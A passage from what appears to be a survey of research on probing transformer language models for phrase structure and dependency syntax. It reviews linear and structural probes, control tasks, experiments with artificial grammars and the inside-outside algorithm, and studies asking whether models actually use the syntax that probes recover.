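| dog | 1 | −1 | sentence |
| chased | 2 | +1 | verb phrase |
| a | 3 | +1 | noun phrase |

The number of shared levels works like an inverted syntactic distance, with the smallest number at the highest boundary. Unlike the distances that Kim and colleagues computed, it can be equal at two neighbouring gaps, so it can describe the flat noun phrase "the old dog" without adding "old dog" as a constituent.

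Vilares and colleagues trained a single linear layer on frozen vectors to predict these labels, then replaced it with a two-layer LSTM that reads the whole sentence. The scores are labelled F1 on the PTB test set, so the phrase type must also be right.

| Frozen vectors | Linear layer | Two-layer LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Random, one per word | 32.9 | 80.7 |
| GloVe | 37.9 | 89.2 |
| ELMo | 69.7 | 92.5 |
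| BERT-base | 78.2 | 92.2 |

With a linear layer, BERT scores 78.2 if its weights are frozen and 93.5 if training also updates them. The best parsers of the time scored 95.8, so even frozen BERT achieves most of a full parser's score. The probe must be weak if the aim is to study BERT, because an LSTM learns English grammar from the 40,000 training sentences. With an LSTM, even random vectors score 80.7, and BERT's lead over ELMo disappears.

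The random vectors also illustrate an objection that Pimentel and colleagues raised in 2020 on information-theoretic grounds. A language model computes its hidden states *H* from the sentence *S* alone, without ever seeing the tree *T*. Processing can lose information but can't add any, so

$$I(T; H) \le I(T; S)$$

where *I* is the information that one thing carries about another. Everything that BERT's vectors could reveal about the tree is already in the raw sentence. On this view, a probe cannot demonstrate that BERT has added syntactic information, and a researcher who wants to measure information should use the strongest probe available instead of the weakest. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* lists the work among its reasons for caution, because probes had only marginal effects on information-theoretic scores.

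The argument is sound, but linear probes measure something else. A random vector for each word still identifies the word, so the random vectors carry nearly all the information in the sentence, and the LSTM can build a good tree from them, but the linear layer can't. Replacing the random vectors with BERT's adds 45 points to the linear layer's score and under 12 to the LSTM's. The 45-point gain measures how much of the parsing BERT has already done before the probe reads its vectors. "BERT encodes constituency" is therefore best taken to mean that a linear layer can extract a tree from BERT's vectors, not that only BERT's vectors contain the information needed to build one.

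### The same probe in ten languages

Random word vectors are a weak control, because a transformer with random weights still mixes information between words. *Assessment of Pre-Trained Models Across Languages and Grammars* (Muñoz-Ortiz, Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2023) repeated the experiment on ten treebanks with multilingual BERT and added a version with random weights. On English, the linear layer scored 12.9 with random weights, 57.3 with the trained weights frozen, and 91.9 when training also updated the model. The averages over the ten languages were 28.2, 60.1 and 85.8.

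They compare languages by the share of the control's errors that the trained weights remove. In English this is (57.3 − 12.9) / (100 − 12.9), or 51%. The share does not grow with treebank size. It is 37% for Swedish, which has 5,000 training trees, and 33% for German, which has 40,000. If the probe were learning grammar from the annotated trees instead of reading it from the vectors, the share should be higher for languages with larger treebanks.

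The model that scores higher when frozen may also not make the better parser after full training. XLM-R averaged 49.6 when frozen, ten points below multilingual BERT, but 86.8 after full training, one point above it. XLM-R's vectors may hold just as much information about phrases, but in a form that a linear layer can't extract.

Vilares and colleagues had suspected that BERT's vectors represent phrases better than dependencies. Guessing a missing word between "the" and "dog" requires some notion of a noun phrase, but it is less clear why it would require links between words. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues looked for this difference and found no clear evidence of it.

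### Phrases in sentences without sense

A probe for syntax may also rely on meaning. "Dutch publishing group" is a likely phrase partly because publishing groups exist and can be Dutch. Maudslay and Cotterell tested for this reliance in 2021 by replacing words in a dependency treebank with invented ones, as in "Jabberwocky". The probes did worse but still beat the baselines.

In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) replaced words in the PTB with other real words. They avoided invented words because a language model has probably never seen them, and so lacks their grammatical properties as well as their meanings. For every word in the PTB, they recorded its part of speech, its dependency relation to its governor and the relations of the words it governs. They then replaced a third or two thirds of the words with others from the treebank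 that matched on all of these. With two thirds replaced, the sentence about Mr. Vinken, chairman of the Dutch publisher Elsevier, becomes "Tata Helpern s chairman plus Elsevier Ohls, a Dutch snaking group".

The paper's summary describes the method as replacing constituents with one another, but the replacements are single words, so each phrase keeps its length and shape. The replacements don't always fit the grammar (one altered sentence contains "did rejected"), so some of any drop in accuracy comes from broken grammar rather than lost meaning.

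They trained linear probes on three tasks:

- **Lowest shared phrase.** Given the vectors of two words, the probe names the smallest phrase that contains both, out of 28 labels. For "old" and "dog" the answer is noun phrase, and for "dog" and "cat" it is sentence. Most pairs in a sentence meet near the top of the tree, so they sampled training pairs to give rare labels more weight.
- **Chunking.** For each word, the probe predicts whether it begins, continues or ends the shortest phrase around it, or forms a phrase alone. A harder version also asks for the type of phrase.
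- **Whole trees.** Three linear classifiers predict the three parts of Vilares and colleagues' labels, this time from the vectors of both neighbouring words and from several layers at once.

The models were DistilBERT, a six-layer model trained to imitate BERT, and the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. On the original sentences, BERT scored 83.0% on the lowest shared phrase, 94.0% on simple chunking and 89.3% on detailed chunking. RoBERTa scored one or two points higher on each.

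The probe's accuracy depends a good deal on how it combines the two words' vectors. With BERT's two vectors concatenated, it reached 83.0% on the lowest phrase containing both words, but with their average it reached only 62.3%. Averaging loses the order of the words and cancels out any large value that only one of them has. For RoBERTa, the left word's vector alone gave 66.5% and the right word's 40.8%. Arps and colleagues expected the left word to do better because English branches to the right, which usually puts the left word closer to the shared phrase.

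### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to check whether a probe has memorised its answers. In the chunking version, each word gets a random label that it keeps in every sentence, so "dog" might always be labelled 3. The language model never learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the label of each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

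For simple chunking, BERT's selectivity was 15.5 points, with the probe scoring 78.5% on random labels. A linear probe can evidently memorise a lot when it reads all of BERT's layers at once, as this one did. Selectivity was 60.6 points on the lowest shared phrase, but the two figures are not comparable because the control for that task gives a random label to each pair of words, and there are far more pairs than words to memorise.

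Selectivity rules out the possibility that a probe memorised words, but the probe could still have learned rules of English from knowing what each word is. Arps and colleagues therefore also trained their probes on a BERT with random transformer weights but trained word embeddings. This network gives the most useful comparison for whole trees, which are scored by labelled F1 on held-out PTB sentences.

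| Training sentences | Test sentences | BERT | RoBERTa | BERT with random transformer weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 80.4 | 82.6 | 51.4 |
| Two thirds of words replaced | Original | 74.6 | 78.3 | 48.0 |
| Two thirds of words replaced | Two thirds replaced | 69.6 | 72.8 | 44.7 |

When both training and test sentences are nonsense, BERT's score falls by almost 11 points and the random network's by nearly seven, so BERT's lead shrinks only from 29 points to 25. Meaning therefore explains little of what pre-training adds to these trees, even if the whole drop is due to meaning rather than broken grammar.

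The four models yield different trees. RoBERTa's trees agree with BERT's at an F1 of 82.8 and with XLNet's at 81.8, about as well as they agree with the gold trees. Two training runs of the probe on RoBERTa agreed at 96.3, so the differences come from the models, not training noise. Arps and colleagues suggest that a parser might do better using two models together.

### Where in the network the probes succeed

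For BERT, the probes for the lowest shared phrase did best at layers 6 to 8, where a probe on a single layer beat one on all the layers combined. For RoBERTa, they did best at layers 4 and 5. Arps and colleagues attribute the drop in the last layers to the training objective, which adapts the vectors there to predicting words. Liu and colleagues found a similar curve on a dependency task, in which a linear probe decides whether two words are linked. BERT-base's score rose from 83.0 before the first layer to 88.8 at layer 9, then fell to 85.9 at layer 12. The first GPT also peaked at layer 9.

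These layers fit the earlier finding that attention in layer 9 gives BERT's best zero-shot trees. The heads in layer 9 compute their weights from the hidden states that layer 8 outputs, so both methods find constituency structure in nearly the same part of the network.

Phrase structure is also spread widely over neurons, the individual numbers in the vectors. On chunking, 20 to 30% of the neurons, drawn from all the layers together, matched the accuracy of the full set, and neurons picked at random did nearly as well as those the probe ranked highest. Arps and colleagues also compared the rankings from original and nonsense sentences. Only 21% of the top tenth of neurons were the same, which they interpret as a sign that different neurons capture syntax and meaning. The redundancy they found suggests a simpler explanation. If almost any fifth of the neurons is enough, a small change in the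 data can reorder the ranking even if no neurons specialize in syntax or meaning.

### Why hidden states need a trained readout

Without training a probe, Kim and colleagues usually got better trees from attention than from hidden states. When they trained a linear probe on gold trees, XLNet's hidden states scored 65.1 at layer 7. The best zero-shot trees from XLNet's attention scored 40.1, and the same kind of probe on an untrained XLNet scored 41.2.

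The layer outputs a syntactic distance for each gap, and the training compares the gaps of a sentence two at a time:

$$L = \sum_{j>i} \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \operatorname{sign}\big(d_i^{\text{gold}} - d_j^{\text{gold}}\big)\,\big(d_i - d_j\big)\Big)$$

Here *d* is the predicted distance and $d^{\text{gold}}$ is the distance from the gold tree. A pair of gaps stops contributing to the loss once the predicted distance at the higher boundary exceeds the other by at least 1. When the two gold distances are equal, the term is constant and does not affect training. The layer therefore learns only to rank the gaps, which is enough for a parser that splits at the largest distance.

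An invented example shows what this learning buys. Suppose each word's hidden state had two numbers, one that tracks which phrase the word is in and one that depends on the word itself:

| | the | old | dog | chased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Word identity | 3 | −4 | 5 | 4 |

The L2 distances between neighbours are 7.0, 9.0 and 1.4, so an untrained formula splits the sentence between "old" and "dog" instead of before "chased". A linear layer can learn to ignore the second number, which changes the distances to 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0 and moves the split to before "chased". In real hidden states, the few dominant numbers that Timkey and van Schijndel found distort the distances in the same way. A head's attention distribution already leaves out most irrelevant information, because the head's matrices select what to compare. An untrained formula applied to attention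 therefore uses a selection that BERT or XLNet learned during pre-training, whereas a probe learns its own selection from gold trees.

The scores are broken down by phrase type to distinguish what the vectors contribute from what the probe learns from the annotated trees. Each score is the percentage of gold phrases of that type recovered from XLNet.

| Phrase type | Zero-shot readout | Probe, untrained network | Probe, best layer |
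|---|---|---|---|
| Noun phrase | 56 | 58 | 82 |
| Prepositional phrase | 38 | 50 | 78 |
| Subordinate clause | 35 | 28 | 61 |
| Adverb phrase | 68 | 41 | 73 |

A probe on an untrained network finds slightly more noun phrases than the zero-shot readout finds in a trained one, so a linear probe can learn to spot many of them from annotated trees alone. But the zero-shot readout finds nearly as many adverb phrases in the trained network as a probe does, and a probe on the untrained network finds far fewer.

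The comparison between hidden states and attention was not quite fair with trained probes either. Kim and colleagues did not train a layer on attention distributions, because a distribution has one number per word and a linear layer needs an input of fixed size. Zeng and Xiong avoided this problem with BERT by retraining its query and key matrices instead.

### The structural probe and the words in between

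The best-known syntactic probe is for dependency trees. Hewitt and Manning introduced the structural probe in 2019, at first for ELMo and BERT. It learns a matrix *B* such that the squared distance between two words' transformed vectors matches the number of links between them in the dependency tree:

$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 \approx \text{links between } i \text{ and } j$$

An algorithm then connects all the words by the set of links with the smallest total distance. The usual score is the share of correct links, ignoring their direction.

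The structural probe measures only distances between words, so it does not represent phrases. Arps and colleagues found that, on the Penn Treebank, 97% of the word groups that a dependency tree defines are also constituents, but only 54% of the constituents appear in the dependency tree. A perfect structural probe would therefore miss almost half of the constituents.

In 2025, *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* tested which properties of a sentence distort the structural probe. It also tested a variant, the polar probe, that reads the type and direction of each link from the angle between vectors. The probes read layer 16 of BERT-large and of two newer left-to-right models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. On ordinary web text, accuracy fell with the distance between linked words and with their depth in the tree. At a depth of ten, the probe did no better than distances between the untransformed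 vectors. Word predictability had almost no effect, which is evidence against the concern that probes respond to familiar word combinations.

Generated sentences separated the effect of the distance between subject and verb from the effect of competing nouns. Adding adverbs between subject and verb, as in "the mouse quickly and silently moves", lengthens the link without adding a competing noun. Three added words cut accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In sentences like "the mouse by the cat moves", the probe often attached "moves" to "cat", or to both nouns, and produced more wrong trees than right ones. It made more errors when "cat" agreed with the verb in number, and also when the verb had the wrong form for its subject. The nearby noun caused somewhat fewer errors with BERT-large, perhaps because its vectors reflect the words on both sides.

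The training data is one likely cause of the errors. Most links in the treebank connect adjacent words, so a probe that favours short links already scores well. The errors may also come from the language model itself, or from a syntactic code that no linear map can decode, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes. Despite these errors, the probes beat both the untransformed vectors and a baseline that uses only the distance between words in the sentence.

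The experiment did not include constituency probes, but they show signs of the same weakness. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues found that XLM-R had much lower F1 on long spans than on short ones. Multilingual BERT did best on the long spans.

### Small structures before large ones

A tree that is complete at layer 7 says nothing about the order in which its parts appeared. *Derivational Probing* (2025) combines the structural probe with a measure from Tenney and co-authors' second paper, the expected layer. For each layer ℓ, a probe reads a weighted average of all the layers up to ℓ and gets a score *S*(ℓ). The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by how much each layer improves the score:

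$$E = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,\big(S(\ell) - S(\ell-1)\big)}{\sum_\ell \big(S(\ell) - S(\ell-1)\big)}$$

If the score rises by 0.2 at layer 1, 0.1 at layer 2 and 0.2 at layer 5, and does not change at any other layer, the expected layer is (0.2 + 0.2 + 1.0) / 0.5 = 2.8.

The study applied this separately to two kinds of link. The large structure links the main verb to its direct dependents, such as "chased" to "dog" and "cat". The small structures link words within the subject, the object or a prepositional phrase, such as "the" and "old" to "dog". The data were 50,000 single-clause Wikipedia sentences, which an automatic parser had annotated.

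In BERT-base and BERT-large, the large structure had a higher expected layer than the small ones in all four sentence patterns studied. BERT thus seems to build phrases first and then attach them to the verb. This agrees with the earlier readouts, which recovered noun phrases easily and verb phrases with difficulty. However, those readouts also failed on verb phrases in the upper layers, where the large structure should already be present.

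Distance between words may partly explain why links higher in the tree appear at later layers. Links inside a noun phrase are mostly short, while the link from a verb to its object spans the object's determiner and adjectives. The 2025 tests suggest that structural probes need more context mixed into the vectors to find long links. If so, long links would appear at later layers regardless of their height in the tree. Comparing small and large structures with links of equal length would separate the effect of distance from that of height.

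The study also looked at the few sentences in which BERT ranked the wrong form of a verb above the correct one. In these cases, the large structure tended to form too early in BERT-base and too late in BERT-large. This evidence is tentative, because BERT-base made only 16 such errors and BERT-large 17, each on 1,000 sentences.

In both the small and medium versions of GPT-2, by contrast, the expected layers of the large and small structures were close together, which *Derivational Probing* interprets as parallel construction. It is one of the few trained syntax probes that cover GPT-2; the constituency probes described above stop at the first GPT or leave out left-to-right models. The comparison with BERT is uneven. Because GPT-2 reads from left to right, a link between "dog" and "chased" can form only in the vector for the later word, "chased". A measure that orders events by layer ignores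 the order in which GPT-2 receives the words, and much of its syntactic processing may follow that order.

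## Transformers trained on artificial grammars

The PTB's annotators did not mark "old dog" as a constituent, though other linguists would have. When a readout disagrees with the treebank, the model, the readout or the annotation may be wrong. Researchers can rule out the annotation as the cause by writing a grammar, generating text from it and training a model on that text. In their 2025 work on parsers that learn from raw text, Arps and colleagues used strings of nested brackets so that they would know the true structure of every string and the distribution the strings came from.

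### Grammars that generate text

A context-free grammar is a set of rules, each of which replaces one symbol with a sequence of symbols or words. Generation begins with a start symbol and continues until only words remain. The grammar is "context-free" because a rule can apply to its symbol whatever stands on either side. A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) also gives each rule a probability, and the probabilities of all the rules for one symbol sum to 1. A toy PCFG for noun compounds needs only three rules, with N (noun) as the start symbol:

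| Rule | Probability |
|---|---|
| N → N N | 0.2 |
| N → dog | 0.5 |
| N → house | 0.3 |

The rules used to generate a string form its tree. This grammar can generate "house dog house" in two ways: ((house dog) house) is a house for a house dog, and (house (dog house)) is a dog house that belongs to the main house. Each tree uses the first rule twice, "house" twice and "dog" once, so each has a probability of 0.2² × 0.3² × 0.5 = 0.0018. No parser could tell from the words which tree the generator used, so researchers prefer to run parsing experiments on grammars in which whole strings rarely have two trees.

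### GPT-2 on grammars that are hard to parse

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) designed grammars much harder to parse than English and trained GPT-2-style models on them from scratch. The journal version (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) reports the same main findings.

The main grammars have seven levels, with one start symbol at the top and three symbols at each level below. The three symbols at the lowest level are the words. Each rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level down. Half the strings from the hardest grammar have more than 247 words.

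With so few symbols, most short stretches of text are ambiguous. If one rule makes "a b" a constituent and another makes "a b c" one, the words "a b c" could be a single constituent, or "a b" followed by the start of the next. A parser has to try both and see which fits the rest of the string. The whole string nearly always has only one tree. English is easier in this respect. In the grammar that Allen-Zhu and Li derived from the PTB, an adverb followed by an adjective always belongs to an adjective phrase, so two neighbouring words can be enough to identify the phrase they belong to.

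GPT-2 learned the easier grammars almost perfectly but did worse on the two hardest. Versions that encode the distance between words instead of each word's absolute position did better.

To find out whether the models had worked out the trees, Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear probes on the last layer's hidden states. For each word and each level of the grammar, one probe predicted the label of the constituent containing the word, and another predicted whether the word was the constituent's last. The probes could draw on the hidden states of all the words in the string. On the hardest grammar, the accuracy for labels was:

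| Level of the constituent | GPT-2 | GPT-2 with relative positions | DeBERTa | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest constituents | 100 | 100 | 100 | 71.3 |
| | 97.6 | 97.5 | 99.6 | 49.9 |
| | 94.3 | 94.8 | 96.3 | 44.6 |
| | 88.4 | 92.9 | 84.0 | 59.1 |
| Largest constituents | 85.9 | 93.5 | 77.5 | 68.6 |

DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT that also learns by filling in masked words, matches the GPT models on small constituents but falls behind on the two highest levels. On the largest constituents, it is only nine points above an untrained network. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that BERT-style models struggle with deep structure. They suggest that a model can guess a masked word by matching patterns in the 20 or so words around it, and so gains little from working out the largest constituents. However, with this probe the weakness appears only on the two hardest of the five main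 grammars. On the other three, DeBERTa scored above 99% at every level.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested a more restricted probe, which read only the hidden states of the last word of each constituent and its immediate neighbours. It recovered the labels almost exactly from the GPT models, but DeBERTa did not store the labels of large constituents in those states. If GPT-2 worked the same way on "the old dog chased a cat", the vector for "dog" would encode that a noun phrase has just ended.

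Small constituents also appeared earlier than large ones in the GPT models, both across layers and during training. After 2,500 training steps, the probe identified the smallest constituents with 99.5% accuracy, but for the largest it did no better than on an untrained network. On English dependency trees, *Derivational Probing* found no such order across GPT-2's layers. The artificial strings are about ten times as long as an average PTB sentence and have more levels of structure, so this order is probably easier to detect in them.

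### Attention between the ends of constituents

The models' attention depended mostly on the distance between words. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore subtracted from each attention weight the average weight for that distance. The remaining attention was strongest from the end of one constituent to the nearest end of another.

A parser based on dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing and combining the answers to smaller ones, would need this pattern. One such algorithm, CKY, stores whether each grammar symbol can generate a given stretch of words. It recognises "the old dog chased a cat" as a sentence by combining the noun phrase "the old dog" with the verb phrase "chased a cat". If the network stores information about each phrase at the phrase's last word, then "cat" has to attend to "dog" to combine the two phrases.

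Allen-Zhu and Li consider the probe results and attention patterns together to be strong evidence that GPT-2 largely imitates dynamic programming, though they could not identify which of the many possible versions it uses. Both findings are correlations, and one of their control models weakens the evidence from attention. In that model, each of the eight heads in a layer spreads its weight evenly over a fixed number of previous words, from one to 255, whatever the words are. The model still learned the grammars better than the standard GPT-2. On the hardest grammar, the probe recovered the largest constituents from it with 93.5% accuracy, the same as from the model with relative positions.

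Because this control's attention never changes with the text, any method that extracts trees from attention would return the same tree for every string of a given length, even though the hidden states contain the correct one. Poor trees from attention are therefore weak evidence that a model lacks phrase structure. Allen-Zhu and Li report that a model with fixed attention does much worse on natural text, so GPT-2's heads must do more there than apply a fixed pattern.

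### The inside-outside algorithm

*Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (Zhao, Panigrahi et al., 2023) compares BERT-style models with a parsing method called the inside-outside algorithm. Given a PCFG and a sentence, the algorithm computes how likely each stretch of words is to be a constituent with a given label. It resembles CKY but adds up the probabilities of all the trees instead of keeping only the best one.

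The first pass runs from short stretches to long ones and computes inside probabilities. The inside probability $I_A(i,j)$ is the probability that symbol *A* generates exactly the words from *i* to *j*. With *p* for the probability of a rule, it is

$$I_A(i,j)=\sum_{A\to B\,C} p(A\to B\,C)\sum_{m=i}^{j-1} I_B(i,m)\, I_C(m+1,j)$$

In the toy grammar, N has an inside probability of 0.3 for "house" and 0.5 for "dog". The rule N → N N has probability 0.2, so the inside probability of N is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03 for both "house dog" and "dog house". The full string, "house dog house", can split after the first or second word. Each split contributes 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.0018, for a total of 0.0036.

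The second pass runs from the whole sentence down to single words and computes each stretch's outside probability, which covers everything except that stretch. For the whole string, the outside probability is 1. For "house dog" it is the probability of the rule that joins it to the last word times the probability of that word, or 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Multiplying the inside and outside probabilities gives 0.03 × 0.06 = 0.0018. Dividing by the string's total probability of 0.0036 gives a probability of one half that "house dog" is a constituent, as expected, since the two trees are equally likely.

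The outside probability of a single word's position depends only on the other words, so the algorithm can also fill in a masked word. For each candidate word, it multiplies the outside probability of each symbol at that position by the probability that the symbol becomes that word, then adds up the results over the symbols. Rescaling these totals to sum to 1 gives the exact probability of each word given the rest of the sentence. Zhao and colleagues prove that no method can achieve a lower loss on BERT's training task on text generated by a PCFG. The toy grammar has only one symbol, so the context makes no difference and the probability of "dog" is always 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. In a grammar of English, the outside probabilities would favour a determiner or an adjective before "dog" over a verb.

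The proof covers only a model's predictions, not how the model computes them. A network that computed the same probabilities in a different way would have the same loss.

### Running the algorithm with attention

Zhao and colleagues also showed how a transformer could carry out the algorithm. The vector at each position stores the inside probabilities of all the stretches that start or end there. The first layer computes these probabilities for two-word stretches, the second for three-word stretches, and so on, with a separate attention head for each symbol.

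The head for symbol *A* at word *i* attends only to the word *j* at the other end of the span. The vector at *i* lists the possible left parts, and the vector at *j* lists the possible right parts. If the learned matrix that compares the two vectors holds the probabilities of *A*'s rules, the attention score equals the sum in the formula above. Computing the outside probabilities takes about the same number of additional layers. Unlike BERT, the construction replaces softmax, which makes the weights sum to 1, with a function that only sets negative scores to zero.

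The network for a PCFG fitted to the PTB, with about 1,600 symbols, would be far larger than BERT. Zhao and colleagues reduced it by keeping only the most frequent symbols and compressing 20 phrase symbols into 15 heads. The table gives the network sizes for a 25-word sentence and the sentence-level F1 on the PTB development set.

| | Exact algorithm | Approximate version | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|
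| Attention heads per layer | 1,600 | 15 | 12 |
| Numbers per vector | 80,000 | 1,275 | 768 |
| Layers | about 50 | 51 | 12 |
| F1 of the trees | 78.8 | 71.3 | |

The approximate version has about as many heads as BERT and is less than twice as wide, but it still needs four times as many layers. Zhao and colleagues say they do not know how to reduce the number of layers.

### What the trained networks compute

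They then trained RoBERTa models of various sizes on ten million sentences generated from the PTB grammar. The words in these sentences are related only through the grammar, so a probe cannot rely on meaning. A linear probe on the best layer recovered trees from held-out generated sentences with these scores:

| Network | Sentence-level F1 |
|---|---|
| Input vectors, before the first layer | under 41 |
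| 1 layer | 63.2 |
| 3 layers | 70.0 |
| 6 layers | 71.2 |
| 12 layers | 71.3 |
| Exact inside-outside algorithm | 81.6 |

The three-layer network does almost as well as the 12-layer one, so these networks can't be following the construction, which needs a new layer for each length of stretch. They must take a shortcut, part of which may be simple. Zhao and colleagues gave a probe with one hidden layer the input vectors of three neighbouring words, before any attention, and its trees scored 62.7. The same kind of probe scored 73.7 on the trained 12-layer network. Adjacent words alone evidently predict much of the tree structure in English-like text.

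Another probe tested more directly for the inside-outside algorithm. It took the vectors of a span's first and last words and predicted the probability that the algorithm assigns to the span being a constituent. On PTB sentences, its predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the true values for two-word spans and 0.77 for ten-word spans. But the probe also reached 0.66 and 0.68 when it had to predict random numbers assigned to pairs of words, so it could memorise a good deal. Its lead over this control shrank from 0.27 for two-word spans to 0.09 for ten-word spans. For ten-word spans, a linear probe did worse on the real values than on the random ones.

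The evidence for the algorithm is thus fairly good for short phrases but thin for long ones. The attention patterns fit it only loosely. Heads in higher layers attend to more distant tokens on average, as expected from the construction, but heads within a single layer attend at many different distances. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may use a quite different mechanism from which a probe can still recover these probabilities.

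### How many layers parsing takes

The number of layers in Zhao and colleagues' construction grows with the length of the sentence. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for models that read from left to right like GPT-2, the number of layers can instead grow with the depth of the grammar. The difference can be large, since a grammar six rules deep can generate strings of 729 words if each rule produces three symbols.

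Their theorem covers grammars without recursion, in which every word is the same number of rules, *d*, below the start symbol and all the rules for a given symbol produce the same number of symbols. For any such grammar, there is a transformer with *d* layers, followed by 5*d* + 7 further layers without attention, that puts almost no probability on words that cannot come next. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this transformer gives the right probabilities to the words that can.

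Each layer has one attention head for every possible tree shape, meaning a tree without its labels. The shape determines the positions of the words in each constituent, so the head can gather them regardless of what the words are. A small network then looks up which rule produces that group of symbols and records the parent symbol for the next layer to use.

The network needs as many heads in each layer as there are possible tree shapes. If every constituent can have two or three parts, there are 12 shapes at depth two, 1,872 at depth three and about 6.6 billion at depth four. Nandakumar and colleagues accept that their result gives no tight bound for a corpus like the PTB.

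*Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) shows that even fewer steps are enough for the simpler task of deciding whether a string belongs to a grammar's language. A transformer that runs the same layers repeatedly, on input padded with extra tokens, needs a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the string's length. Depth alone is therefore no reason to think that a 12-layer model can't parse, but neither result covers what a model of BERT's width learns in training.

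Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, generated strings from grammars with random rules and trained networks to predict the symbol at the top of the tree. They propose that a network learns to do this by grouping short sequences of neighbouring words that are correlated in the same way with the top symbol, treating each group as one symbol, and repeating the process a level higher. From this they predicted how the number of training examples needed grows with the number of rules and symbols, and the prediction held for both convolutional networks and transformers. Their explanation also implies that a network would struggle to learn a grammar without such local correlations, even if it had enough layers to parse it. Unlike these networks, BERT and GPT-2 are never given the correct top symbol during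 training.

### From artificial text to BERT and GPT-2

Both models are easily large enough to learn English grammar. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-style models on the PTB grammar, using parts of speech in place of words and leaving out rare rules, a model with 135,000 parameters produced grammatical strings about 95% of the time. Standard GPT-2 has hundreds of times as many parameters. But training on a grammar that such a small network can learn does little to force a large one to parse thoroughly, and the score of 62.7 from three neighbouring words also suggests this.

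The proof that parsing is the optimal strategy does not carry over to natural text, because no PCFG generates it. In a PCFG, the choice of noun in "the old dog chased a ___" depends only on the structure around the gap, not on the word "chased". In real text, "cat" is far more likely than "theory" in that gap, and a model that learns such associations can predict many words without a tree. Parsing may still help a model, but training only minimizes the loss, and the model can lower it in other ways.

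DeBERTa's weakness on large constituents may not carry over to BERT either. The 20 words around a gap are a small part of a 250-word string but most of an average PTB sentence, which has about 25 words. A BERT that used only those 20 words would still have access to most phrases in full.

The finding about where GPT-2 stores constituents could matter more for the readouts, because Kim, Li and Lee's span scores are higher for heads in which all the words of a phrase attend to similar words. If a model records "the old dog" only at "dog", then "the" and "old" need not attend to similar words as "dog" does, so the model could parse well and still score badly. That would fit GPT-2's failure to gain from chart parsing, although its triangular attention matrix could cause the same failure by itself.

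## Whether the models use the structure that is read out

A linear probe can tell with about 85% accuracy, from BERT's vectors, whether a word begins a phrase. Reading information out of a model doesn't show whether the model uses it, and BERT might still predict the same words if this information were removed.

Researchers have three ways to test whether a model uses constituency structure. Some compare readout scores with how well models handle grammar, since a structure that a model relies on should affect its performance. Others remove information from inside the model, or swap in a vector from another sentence, and measure what changes. Luo did a crude version of this by switching off the heads that parse well, and the results differed between BERT and RoBERTa. Others set a task in which a model that groups words into constituents should behave differently from one that doesn't.

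### Probe scores and grammatical judgements

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) made the comparison across 32 models with openly available weights. They measured behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 test sets with 1,000 sentence pairs each. One sentence in each pair is grammatical and the other is not, as with "the old dogs chase a cat" and "the old dogs chases a cat". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. For models that fill in masked words, Agarwal and colleagues masked each word in turn and added up the log-probabilities of the masked words.

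The 32 models include four sizes of GPT-2 and two of RoBERTa, but not BERT itself. The three probes are the structural probe for dependency trees, a variant of it, and a probe that picks out each word's governor, so none of them concerns constituency. Agarwal and colleagues trained them on PTB sentences and then ran them on BLiMP's grammatical sentences.

Models with better probe scores did not reliably do better on BLiMP. The structural probe's score explained about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy between models, which could easily be chance (p = 0.12), and the governor probe's score explained none. The syntactic probes gave a significant result for only one of BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena, where two of them predicted accuracy on pairs like "many girls insulted themselves" and "many girls insulted herself". But a control probe that had learned only how similar words are in meaning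 also predicted accuracy on one phenomenon, irregular word forms. With so many comparisons, an isolated correlation is weak evidence.

They also checked individual sentences. In a test of agreement, the link between subject and verb ought to matter most, so a model whose probe finds that link should tend to choose the right verb form. In three of four difficult test sets, covering agreement and displaced question words, whether the probe found the key link matched whether the model chose correctly only 40 to 60% of the time for most models, compared with 50% for two coin tosses.

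A regression over 32 models could miss their use of syntax. If every model relied on syntax to the same degree, and their BLiMP scores differed because some had learned more vocabulary, the regression would find nothing. The sentence-level results avoid this problem by comparing each model with itself, but they depend on the probe being right about single sentences, and the 2025 tests showed that structural probes often attach a verb to the wrong nearby noun. The study is therefore better evidence that probe scores don't predict grammatical behaviour than that models don't use syntax, and it leaves open whether constituency scores would predict that behaviour any better.

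Graichen and colleagues found a similar mismatch across the literature. Probing studies report success about equally often for every grammatical phenomenon, while the models' behaviour varies widely. Median BLiMP accuracy is above 85% for all the agreement categories but below 75% for several others, including quantifiers.

### Structure inside the model that its answers lack

*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) looks for this mismatch in a single construction. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary would leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John would. A model that always picks the nearest noun gets the first sentence right and the second wrong. The relation is a dependency between a verb and its understood subject, so the study doesn't concern constituency. It also tests much newer models than BERT and GPT-2, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 4 families.

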